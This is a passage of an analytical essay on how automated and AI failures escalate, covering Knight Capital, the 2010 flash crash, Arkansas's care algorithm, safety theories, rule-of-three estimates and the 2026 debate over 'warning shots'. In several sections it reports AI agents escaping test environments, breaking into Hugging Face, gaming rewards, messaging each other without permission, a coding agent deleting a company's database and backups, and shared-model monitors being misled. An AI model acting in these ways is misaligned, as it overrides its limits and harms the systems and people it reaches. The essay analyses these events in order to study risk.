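But the OECD's definition does not require a sudden event, a whole town or a single cause. If a group of families with something in common can count as a community, and if AI only has to contribute indirectly, then the Dutch scandal was an AI disaster, although it ended before the OECD defined the term. This reading follows the text more closely than the narrow one does. Its weakness is that nobody knows how much of the harm the model caused, which better records from the tax authority might have shown.

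People who claim that no AI disaster has happened should therefore specify what kind of disaster they mean. The claim is well supported if it is limited to sudden failures, but without that limit it is probably false under the OECD's own definition.

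## What makes the harm from a failure grow or stop

*Escalation* is the growth of a small failure into a large one. The amount of harm often has little to do with how bad the original mistake was. In 2012 a technician at the American stockbroker Knight Capital copied new software to seven computers instead of eight, and the firm lost more than $460 million. When a chatbot invents a court case, the mistake is arguably worse, but it causes no harm if the lawyer checks the citation.

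### The factors of escalation

For a failure that does harm at a steady pace, a rough formula covers much of what matters:

lasting harm = people exposed × harm to each per day × days until it stops × share that nobody can undo

Suppose an error in a benefits system underpays 5,000 people by $10 a day. After 100 days they have lost $5 million. If the agency repays 80% of that, the lasting loss is $1 million. If somebody notices the same error after two days, the loss is $100,000 before repayment and $20,000 after it.

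*Exposure* is the number of people or other systems that a failure can reach. The harm to each of them depends largely on the system's *authority to act*, meaning what it can do without anyone's agreement. A system that can only suggest a payment does no harm until a clerk accepts the suggestion. How long the harm lasts depends on whether people notice it and can stop it. Speed matters mainly because it affects how much harm occurs before detection, so a slow failure that nobody sees can do as much damage as a fast one. *Reversibility* is how much of the harm people can undo afterwards. For example, an agency can repay money but can't undo a missed operation.

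Harm doesn't always grow steadily, though. A failure can spread through links to other systems, exposing more people as it continues. A model that many services share can fail in all of them at once. Someone causing harm deliberately looks for the weakest point and tries again after each setback.

A *barrier* is anything that can stop a failure from causing harm, or stop the harm from spreading. A second technician, a spending limit and a court can all be barriers.

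### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight's order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. The new software of July 2012 reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Reusing the switch would have been harmless if the technician had installed the new software on all eight servers, but one kept the old code and nobody checked the installation.

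When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders and had no counter to stop it. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or almost 19,000 per order.

Knight had several apparent barriers. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened, so detection wasn't the main problem. They had no procedure for disconnecting the router, and they tried to repair it while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

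If the loss had built up evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million. An automatic halt after one minute would have limited the loss to not much more than the $7.5 million Knight lost in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight survived that loss and fixed the system involved, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

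### The flash crash, 2010

Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, an automatic halt did exist. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows an index of large American companies. The company's software was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

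This rule made the selling speed up when the market was in trouble. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the software's target is to sell 900. During the crash the volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level, which would raise the target in this example to about 7,200. High volume didn't mean there were plenty of buyers. Within 13 minutes the E-Mini had fallen 5.1%, and the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

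At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes they rose 6.4%. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore seems to have worked by giving buyers time to come back, even though the original cause was still present. The evidence for this is mostly the timing, since nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded the pause had worked well but might be too short if there were also important news.

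The pause covered only the E-Mini. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% away from the shares' starting prices. Being able to cancel trades limited the harm. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 as erroneous, according to PlanSponsor's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, and agreed with the regulator to test five-minute halts for any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes.

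Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. They recommend more short pauses in trading instead of taxes or limits on fast trading. This recommendation fits the events well because the market could collapse without any single trader's program malfunctioning.

### The Arkansas care algorithm, 2016 to 2018

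In January 2016 Arkansas began to use an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled and frail elderly people. Until then, a visiting nurse had decided. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours a week. The algorithm gave her 32, although her condition hadn't improved.

Nearly half of the people on the programme lost hours, according to Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care*. The people who sued the state alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They noticed at once, but they had no way to find out what was wrong with the calculation. The state didn't know either. It hadn't projected how large the cuts would be, their lawyer Kevin De Liban says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), so officials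 had no forecast to check the actual cuts against.

People could appeal, but at one point only nine of 196 appeals had succeeded. A successful appeal protected only the person who made it, because the algorithm stayed the same for everyone else. Idaho had a similar problem with its formula for home care. Officials told people who appealed that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise", according to a civil liberties lawyer in The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

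According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, seven people sued in state court in January 2017. In February a judge forbade the agency to cut the plaintiffs' hours, but the order covered no one else. In May 2018 the court barred the agency from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. By then the algorithm had been in use for more than 28 months.

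The court ruled against the agency because it hadn't given the public proper notice of the change, not because the algorithm was wrong. The litigation revealed the errors with diabetes and cerebral palsy, but those errors can't explain all the cuts. The diabetes error affected about 19% of the people on the programme and the cerebral palsy error hundreds more, so many others apparently lost hours because the method worked as intended, and even a perfect test for coding errors would not have prevented those cuts.

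Restoring the hours could not make up for the care that people had already missed. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, which gives the claimants' account, describes bed sores and missed medical appointments. In 2019 Arkansas moved to a new system, and De Liban told The Markup that the new assessment disqualified about 30% of the people who had previously qualified.

### Which of these cases used AI

| | Flash crash | Knight Capital | Arkansas |
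|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | 36 minutes, including the recovery | 45 minutes | More than 28 months |
| First to notice | Exchange software and traders | Knight's staff | The people who lost care |
| What stopped it | A five-second pause and returning buyers | Staff, after a failed repair | A court |
| What people could undo | Nearly 21,000 trades | Little of the firm's loss | The cuts in hours, but not the missed care |
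| AI | None known | No | Only on a broad definition |

The fund company's program and Knight's router followed fixed rules. Some of the other traders' programs in 2010 may have used machine learning, but the official account doesn't depend on it. The AI Incident Database calls the Arkansas algorithm an AI system, and Hoffmann uses it as an example of AI failure. But the algorithm sorted people into categories with something like a flowchart, so anyone who excludes Robodebt should probably exclude it too.

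These are therefore cases about automation, and they are useful here because authority, speed and reversibility matter in the same way however developers built the software. AI is harder to repair, though, because engineers can rarely find a fault by reading a trained model, while Knight's engineers could in principle read their code and find the missing counter.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), tried to explain why some technologies seem to turn trivial failures into large accidents. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it rests on two properties.

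*Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways that no operator can immediately foresee. *Tight coupling* means that there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two parts, a phrase *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes from the book, so whatever happens in one directly affects the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such systems small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody can stop in time. By "normal" he meant that the accident follows from how the system is built, though it may still be very rare.

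He also argued that adding warnings and safeguards can't solve the problem, because each one makes the system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

The Knight incident fits the theory well. An unused function, a moved counter, a reused switch and a missed server were each harmless alone, and the market moved too fast for anyone to work out how they had combined. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, think AI systems inside organisations have both properties too, because a model's output can pass quickly through automated steps into decisions that are hard to reverse.

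The Arkansas case fits the theory badly. The theory is about accidents that happen too fast for the people in charge to control. In Arkansas there was plenty of time to step in, with months between assessments, and the harm continued because nobody with the power to stop it was looking. Much of the other recorded harm from AI doesn't fit the theory either.

A more general objection is that the theory is very hard to prove wrong. There is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so people can find both in any system that has had an accident, and can say that any safe system just hasn't had its accident yet. Designers can also change both properties, so calling accidents "inevitable" is too strong. Perrow himself thought that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

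An MIT paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, proposes a systems approach as an alternative. Popchanovska and colleagues describe one such approach, the engineer Nancy Leveson's STAMP model. It treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when the limits on a system are missing or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late. Knight had a $2 million limit that nothing enforced and 97 emails that nobody acted on. This explanation seems more useful than Perrow's because it identifies what Knight could have changed.

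### Layers of barriers

In *Human error: models and management* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. When a failure gets through one slice, the next normally stops it. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up and let the failure through.

Reason distinguished two sources of holes. *Active failures* are mistakes that people make on the spot, such as leaving a server out of an update. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers and managers left in the system earlier, sometimes years before, such as the function that Knight had left untested since 2005.

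The arithmetic of layers is encouraging as long as the holes are independent. Suppose that 1,000 initial failures occur in a year and that each of three barriers fails one time in ten. Then

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

failure a year gets through. But suppose that the second and third barriers each fail half the time once the one before has failed. Then the number is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25.

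Testing each barrier separately might not reveal the difference. The second barrier can still fail one time in ten overall if it fails about 5.6% of the time when the first has worked and 50% of the time when the first has failed. Someone who tested the barriers one by one and multiplied the failure rates would expect one harmful failure a year and get 25.

The example also suggests that money may be better spent on improving a barrier than on adding one. A fourth barrier that fails half the time, like the last two, would reduce the 25 to 12.5. Replacing the third barrier with one that fails independently, one time in ten, would reduce the 25 to 5.

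When several systems or barriers fail together because they share a weakness, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its database, had backups, but the agent's access token could delete those as well. The backups protected the data against a broken disk but not against misuse of that token. Similarly, if an AI monitor is built on the same model as the agent it watches, an argument that misleads the agent may well mislead the monitor too.

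The Swiss cheese model's main weakness is that it doesn't explain why the holes line up. Someone who already knows that two reviewers are anchoring on the same score can draw this as two aligned holes, but someone who didn't know wouldn't discover it from the drawing. Some accidents may not involve a hole. Popchanovska and colleagues describe another model, FRAM, in which ordinary variation in several steps adds up to a failure. For example, a plausible but wrong AI answer can pass through review, publication and a decision even when each step works as intended.

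### Failures that try again

The figure of one in 1,000 also assumes that failures arrive at random. An attacker who has to start over each time would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the attacker can instead keep the progress already made, each barrier takes ten attempts on average, so all three take about 30.

An AI agent that looks for another way round whenever something blocks it puts the same kind of pressure on barriers as an attacker does, even when no human means any harm. A barrier that is good enough against accidents may therefore be far too weak against such an agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could also leave one another messages, so one agent's progress could help the rest.

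### How 150 failures spread and came to light

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studied failures in systems built from several AI components. Such a system typically has a part that searches for documents, a language model that writes an answer from them, tools the model can use, and software that coordinates the rest. The researchers collected 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each report had to identify a root cause and describe a failure that affected users or set off an alert to the engineers on duty.

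The failures were spread fairly evenly across the components. Document search accounted for 38, answer writing for 31, tools for 29, coordination for 28, and data passing between components for 24.

In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others. When a tool responded slowly, for example, the coordinating software kept each request open while it waited, which used up memory and blocked other requests. In eight of ten such cases, one slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60% to 80% within minutes.

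Silent failures were more common. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong answers that passed every automatic check. One company's search component used a model to turn documents and questions into strings of numbers, which it then compared. A scheduled job switched to a new model for the documents, while the questions still went through the old one. The average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the component still returned as many documents as before, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

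Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, about 500 times the 12-minute average for crashes. The true gap is probably larger, because failures that nobody has noticed have no root-cause reports and so aren't counted. A few very long cases could also be raising the average for silent failures.

The researchers then built a system with six components and deliberately introduced faults. They ran each of 23 scenarios 100 times, with and without safeguards. One safeguard was a *circuit breaker*, software that cuts off a component after repeated errors, much like the pause in the flash crash. With it, a failure reached an average of 0.4 components, down from 3.8. Giving each component its own memory and other resources reduced the share of affected requests from 78% to 28%. Checks on the quality of what passed between components caught 73% of the silent failures.

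These results come from one small system under controlled conditions, and Paul and Nandy say they aren't guarantees. A combination of safeguards cut recovery time by 71% compared with systems that had only basic monitoring, which is a weak baseline. The experiment also couldn't settle Perrow's objection, because it measured how well the safeguards dealt with planned faults, not what new faults they might cause over years of use.

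At least one of the incidents can't have happened quite as described. A rounding error supposedly changed 0.85 into 0.85000000000000001 and made a strict comparison fail, but standard computer arithmetic stores both as the same number. The contrast between silent failures and crashes is more convincing because it matches what Microsoft's engineers found when they used older monitoring tools on new AI services.

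### What has kept AI harms small

Incident records seldom include the barriers that worked, so any ranking of these factors depends partly on judgement. The limited authority given to AI systems seems to have mattered most. Most chatbots can only produce text, so a person usually has time to doubt it before acting on it. In Wang and colleagues' study of agent failures, nearly all the cases where people had no time to intervene involved highly autonomous systems.

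This protection is weakening wherever people give agents passwords and permission to act, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Public agencies are moving in the same direction as their workload grows. American health and food programmes are due to introduce stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks next year, and Axios reports that some of the extra work is going to AI instead of government staff. An eligible person can already lose their benefits over a small mismatch between two forms.

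A system can also gain authority when a human step remains. Arkansas still sent a person to every assessment, but that person typed the answers into a computer and read out the result.

Early detection has probably limited harm less than people might hope. If silent failures last for days in systems that engineers maintain, and for years in a benefits programme, then the harm has often stayed small because each wrong answer did little damage. If the same unreliable system had more authority, its failures would do more harm each day and last just as long.

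Engineers can often limit the harm from a software failure by restoring an earlier version. This doesn't undo a data leak or a death, and it depends on backups that the failing system can't reach.

The separation between AI systems has also limited harm, because one company's bad chatbot mostly affects that company's customers. Shared models weaken this protection. Suppose 100 services each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they run on unrelated systems, about one will fail each year, and there is practically no chance that all of them will fail together. If they all rely on one model, and every serious failure comes from a fault in that model, the average is still one failure a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together and a 99% chance that none do. A hospital that loses its AI system for a day can usually borrow capacity from nearby hospitals,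 unless they have lost the same system.

Real services lie between these extremes, because they add their own instructions, data and checks to a shared model. A developer who finds a fault in the shared model can also repair it for everyone. But someone has to recognise the fault first, and wide use doesn't ensure that. Health care providers across the United States used a tool from Optum to choose patients for extra help. The tool estimated need from past spending. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others who were just as ill, so Black patients made up only 17.7% of those selected. Without the bias, the figure would have been 46.5%, according to research that The Markup describes.

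In home care, the same approach can cause trouble in one state after another. interRAI, the organisation behind the Arkansas algorithm, supplies its tools to many American states. Dow (2026), citing NBC News, writes that almost 900 disabled people in Nebraska have now faced similar cuts under one of interRAI's algorithms. The Arkansas judgment was eight years old by then, but it applied only in Arkansas.

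The role of adversaries is the hardest to assess. In most recorded cases of misuse, users were trying to make money, gain influence or humiliate particular people, and few seem to have tried to do as much damage as possible. This pattern reflects what users have wanted so far rather than any safeguard.

The barriers people can build are mostly ordinary precautions. Hoffmann advises developers to assume that attackers will compromise parts of an AI system, and not to let an important decision depend on a single input. She also wants deployers to run their own complaint procedures with human review, because few people can afford to go to court. An agent's equivalent of the exchange's pause is a limit on deletions, payments or messages that separate software enforces and the agent has no permission to change. Such a limit can work before anyone understands what has gone wrong, but it has to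 be in place before the failure starts.

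## What small incidents tell us about the chance of a disaster

By June 2026 the AIID held about 1,500 incidents, and none of them was a sudden failure that overwhelmed a town or a country. Many people find this reassuring. Written out, the reasoning is roughly:

1. AI systems have caused many incidents.
2. None of those incidents became a disaster.
3. Future incidents will be much like past ones.
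4. So an AI disaster is unlikely.

The argument works only if there have been many occasions on which a disaster could have happened, and the many incidents AI systems have caused don't by themselves show that. The camera that mistook a bald head for a football could have made the same mistake a million times without endangering anyone. The 1,500 cases also aren't a fair sample of AI failures, because they are the ones that journalists and editors happened to pick up.

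Whether any incident became a disaster depends on the definition. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal arguably meets the OECD's definition, which would make the count one instead of zero. Nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone, so the absence of one from the records is very weak evidence that it can't happen.

People tend not to state the claim about future incidents, which is the weakest of the three. Even if it were true, the three claims would support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to.

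### The rule of three

Medical researchers have a quick way to judge a clean record, for example when a new drug has killed nobody in a trial. Suppose that each incident has the same chance p of becoming a disaster and that incidents don't affect one another. The chance of getting through n incidents without a disaster is then

(1 − p)^n.

If p were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, researchers reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

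p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if none of 1,500 incidents was a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a disaster is 3/1,500, or 0.2% per incident. At an assumed 400 incidents a year, a little below the AIID's recent pace, this bound allows an average of 400 × 0.002 = 0.8 disasters a year. The chance of at least one disaster in any given year would then be about 55%.

The figure of 0.8 a year is an upper bound, not a forecast. A record of 1,500 incidents without a disaster can't rule out a very high rate, but it would look the same if the true rate were one disaster in a thousand years. If the Dutch scandal counts as the one disaster among the 1,500, the upper bound rises to about 1.3 a year.

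We can also infer less from the large number of small incidents than it seems. If the AIID's editors had been stricter and recorded half as many, there would be 750 incidents without a disaster, and the bound would double to 0.4% per incident. But there would also be only 200 incidents a year, so the yearly bound would still be 200 × 0.004 = 0.8. As long as incidents arrive at a steady pace, the yearly bound depends only on how long the record has lasted without a disaster. At 400 a year, 1,500 incidents cover only three years and nine months.

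### Why AI breaks the rule's assumptions

The rule gives every incident the same chance of becoming a disaster, which is plainly false for AI. If only 30 of the 1,500 incidents involved a system with enough access and authority to cause a disaster, the upper bound for each incident of that kind would be about 10%. Eight of them a year would again give an upper bound of 0.8 disasters a year. But if companies gave many more agents that kind of access, and the eight became 32, the bound would rise to 3.2. The total number of incidents would rise only from 400 to 424 a year, which would be easy to miss.

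Incidents also affect one another, or at least have common causes. If the 1,500 incidents came from 50 models, and each model either had a disastrous fault or didn't, the record would be closer to 50 trials than to 1,500. The bound would then be 6% per model.

AI systems also change. Doctors can apply a drug trial's results to later patients because those patients take the same drug, but AI developers replace their models every few months. OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach only internally, so outsiders would have learned little about it from years of experience with public chatbots.

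None of this shows that a disaster is likely. But the absence of disasters so far reflects the systems people have used and the ways they have used them, so it is weak evidence about the safety of agents with new abilities and wider permissions.

### Heavy-tailed harm

Under the rule of three, each incident counts as either a disaster or not. Another approach is to look at how the size of the harm varies and extrapolate from small cases to large ones.

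Some quantities hardly vary. The tallest man on record was less than twice as tall as the average man, so measuring a thousand men gives a good idea of the tallest one anybody is likely to meet. Deaths in wars are very different, because the largest wars have killed thousands of times as many people as a typical one. Such quantities are *heavy-tailed*. A common formula for them is the power law

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a).

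Here X is the harm from an incident, m is the smallest harm counted, and P(X > x) is the chance that the harm exceeds x. The smaller the exponent a, the more slowly large harms become rare, and the heavier the tail.

If a = 1 and we count only losses of at least $10,000, the chance that a loss exceeds $100,000 is one in 10, and the chance that it exceeds $10 million is one in 1,000. At every size, a loss 100 times larger is 100 times rarer. Large losses are rare, but their probability falls more slowly with size than the probability of very tall men does with height.

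Averages are misleading under such a law. When a = 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute as much to total harm in the long run as losses between $10,000 and $100,000, because the larger losses are rarer in the same proportion as they are larger. A record of 1,500 incidents will almost certainly contain no billion-dollar losses, so its average will usually be too low. If the recorded average were $90,000, one more incident costing $10 billion would raise it to about $6.8 million. In theory the average for a = 1 is infinite, and in practice it depends on the largest possible loss.

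The exponent matters enormously. This table again uses $10,000 as the smallest loss and assumes 400 such incidents a year.

| Exponent a | Losses above $100,000 | Chance that a loss exceeds $10 billion | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% | 1 in 63,000 | 160 years |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 1 million | 2,500 years |
| 1.2 | 6% | 1 in 16 million | 40,000 years |

Some of these figures are quite reassuring, so heavy tails aren't always a reason for alarm. But 0.8 and 1.2 would look fairly similar in a record of small losses, even though they differ by a factor of 250 for the largest losses. A statistician could tell them apart with 1,500 accurately measured losses, but AI incident records rarely include a measured loss, and MIT's severity levels are too coarse and uncertain to replace one.

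Even a perfect estimate of *a* would describe only the range in which losses have occurred. Extrapolating from $10 million to $10 billion assumes that the same process produces both losses. If small losses come from chatbots' mistakes and a very large one would come from an agent that gets into a bank's systems, we can learn almost nothing from the small losses about how often the large one will happen.

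### Heinrich's ratio

People who work in industrial safety have argued for decades about whether the number of minor accidents indicates the chance of a major one. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. People usually draw *Heinrich's ratio* as a pyramid, with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

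The exact numbers don't deserve much trust. Heinrich's original records are apparently lost, so nobody can check his figures. He also counted an injury as major if someone reported it to an insurer or a compensation board, which could include a broken wrist. No level of the pyramid corresponds to a disaster. For AI, the ratio would be meaningless because incident databases record harm much more thoroughly than harmless failures.

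The more important objection is that minor and major accidents can have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers had overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its declining personal injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly measure accidents such as slips, falls and cuts. A company can prevent these with handrails and gloves and still have a faulty level gauge on a tower.

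In the same way, an AI company could prevent many small incidents by stopping its chatbot from inventing court cases, without making its agents any less likely to break into other people's computers.

Small and large incidents sometimes share a cause, as with the near misses that preceded the TWA and Lion Air crashes. A small incident is good evidence about a larger one if the same process could cause both and only luck, or a safeguard that could have failed, kept the harm small.

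Some of the 2026 agent breaches pass this test. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, lists four patterns that OpenAI blamed for the attack on Hugging Face: cheating to get a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. None of these is specific to Hugging Face, so the same tendencies could lead agents into a hospital's network if it seemed to hold something useful.

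For cases like these, one can estimate the chance of a disaster step by step instead of counting how many have happened. Suppose that agents get out of their test environments 50 times a year, that one escape in 10 reaches a system on which many others depend, and that one in 20 of those does large-scale damage before anyone stops it. That would give

50 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.25 disasters a year.

These numbers are invented. Good records of near misses could supply real ones for the first two, but the last would remain mostly a guess until a disaster happened. Unlike a total of 1,500 incidents, though, the method shows which barrier the guess is about, so people can test that barrier.

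### The debate about warning shots

In discussions of AI, a *warning shot* is a small disaster or an alarming failure that prompts people to act to prevent a larger disaster. If warning shots are likely to occur and to work, small incidents lower the chance of a disaster as well as providing evidence about it, but otherwise it is dangerous to wait for one before acting.

The optimistic view is that societies learn from accidents. Aviation is the usual example, and spaceflight is another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), discuss both in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025). In January 1967 a cabin fire killed all three Apollo 1 astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground. Engineers found that damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe had probably started the fire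 and that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven missions NASA later sent to land on the moon succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies can't learn in this way. NASA's engineers understood every component of the rocket, but when a model misbehaves, nobody can find the faulty part as they found the damaged wire. The developer instead retrains the model until the bad behaviour is rare. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, which was still a problem months after cases that ended in psychosis and suicide.

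The Hugging Face breach fits this objection only partly. Investigators reconstructed in detail how the agents got out, and engineers can close those routes much as NASA replaced flammable materials. The investigators know far less about why the models kept going when they should have stopped. So companies can learn a good deal about containment from such a breach, but much less about the models.

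Others doubt that people will pay attention at all. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, points out that little about the Hugging Face breach was new:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
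- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims.
- In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.
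- On 1 July, a security company described what it considered the first ransomware attacker automated from start to finish.

The essay suggests that the July breach got more attention partly because the companies themselves told the public that it mattered, and partly because it made a good story. This is plausible, but a handful of cases can't rule out other explanations. The breach may simply have been more alarming, because OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown software flaw, as the essay acknowledges, and no human attacker was directing them.

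People can also notice a disaster and draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the COVID-19 pandemic. The mere possibility that the virus came from a laboratory might have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, but this research continued largely unrestricted. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a terrorist made a biological weapon with AI's help, AI companies might call for even faster development to build better defences.

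They argue that the most dangerous systems would give no warning, because a superintelligent system that wanted to take control would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and it might lead to rules that cover weak systems but not superintelligent ones. They also don't expect harm to increase smoothly with ability. They write that an AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence" wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

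If this is right, we can't estimate the chance of the worst case from small incidents, because the dangerous system wouldn't appear in the record until it succeeded. One reply is that AI abilities are uneven. A model could be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at judging whether it will get away with using them, and it might act early because its developer is about to replace it. The 2026 breaches show that models capable enough to frighten people can still get caught, but that isn't evidence that a more capable model would be. Yudkowsky and Soares never denied that weaker systems would misbehave visibly.

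In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics for treating superintelligence as so powerful that institutions no longer matter. They want a wide range of defences and think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

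This suggests that the effect of a warning shot depends less on how frightening the incident is than on what institutions can do in response. An agency with investigators and legal powers may learn more from a minor breach than a country without them would from a major one. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week is also safer, even if nobody heeded the last warning. The main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether there would be time to recover. Resilience helps against a failure that leaves most of society working, but it would help very little against an opponent that could defeat every defence at once.

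### How people responded to the 2026 breaches

The breaches offer some evidence about these views, although it is only one episode and it isn't over.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several early warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This counts against the optimistic view, because OpenAI had more information and more reason to act than anyone else.

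Politicians reacted fairly quickly after the breach became public. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data. But Altman had been in Washington the week before to push for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

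Commentators disagreed about what the warning was. In July Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to accept what the breach implied. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, blamed the people who had lowered the safeguards and kept the test running. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the agents were poorly restricted rather than "hacking", and that the panic came from accepting the industry's story about how powerful its products are. Higgins is right about the poor restrictions, but an agent that exploits an unknown flaw to get into another company's servers is hacking in the ordinary sense. These interpretations lead to different remedies, such as safer models, stricter companies or less credulous journalists, so the breach could easily have less effect than its publicity suggests.

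Polls show that Americans are worried about AI, but it is hard to say how much of the worry came from the breaches. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported before the breaches, 27% thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, but only 6% ranked it among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

In September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin for the difference is roughly 4 points (3 × √2 ≈ 4.2), so the rise could be chance. OpenAI had already disclosed the breach before the August poll, so any real rise might be due more to later news, such as the researcher who left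 Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. The summer's events apparently did not convince most Americans that agents acting by themselves are the main danger.

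Support for action is nevertheless strong. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% held that view and that leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Neither public opinion nor the companies' requests had settled the matter, which fits the view that institutions decide what a warning achieves.

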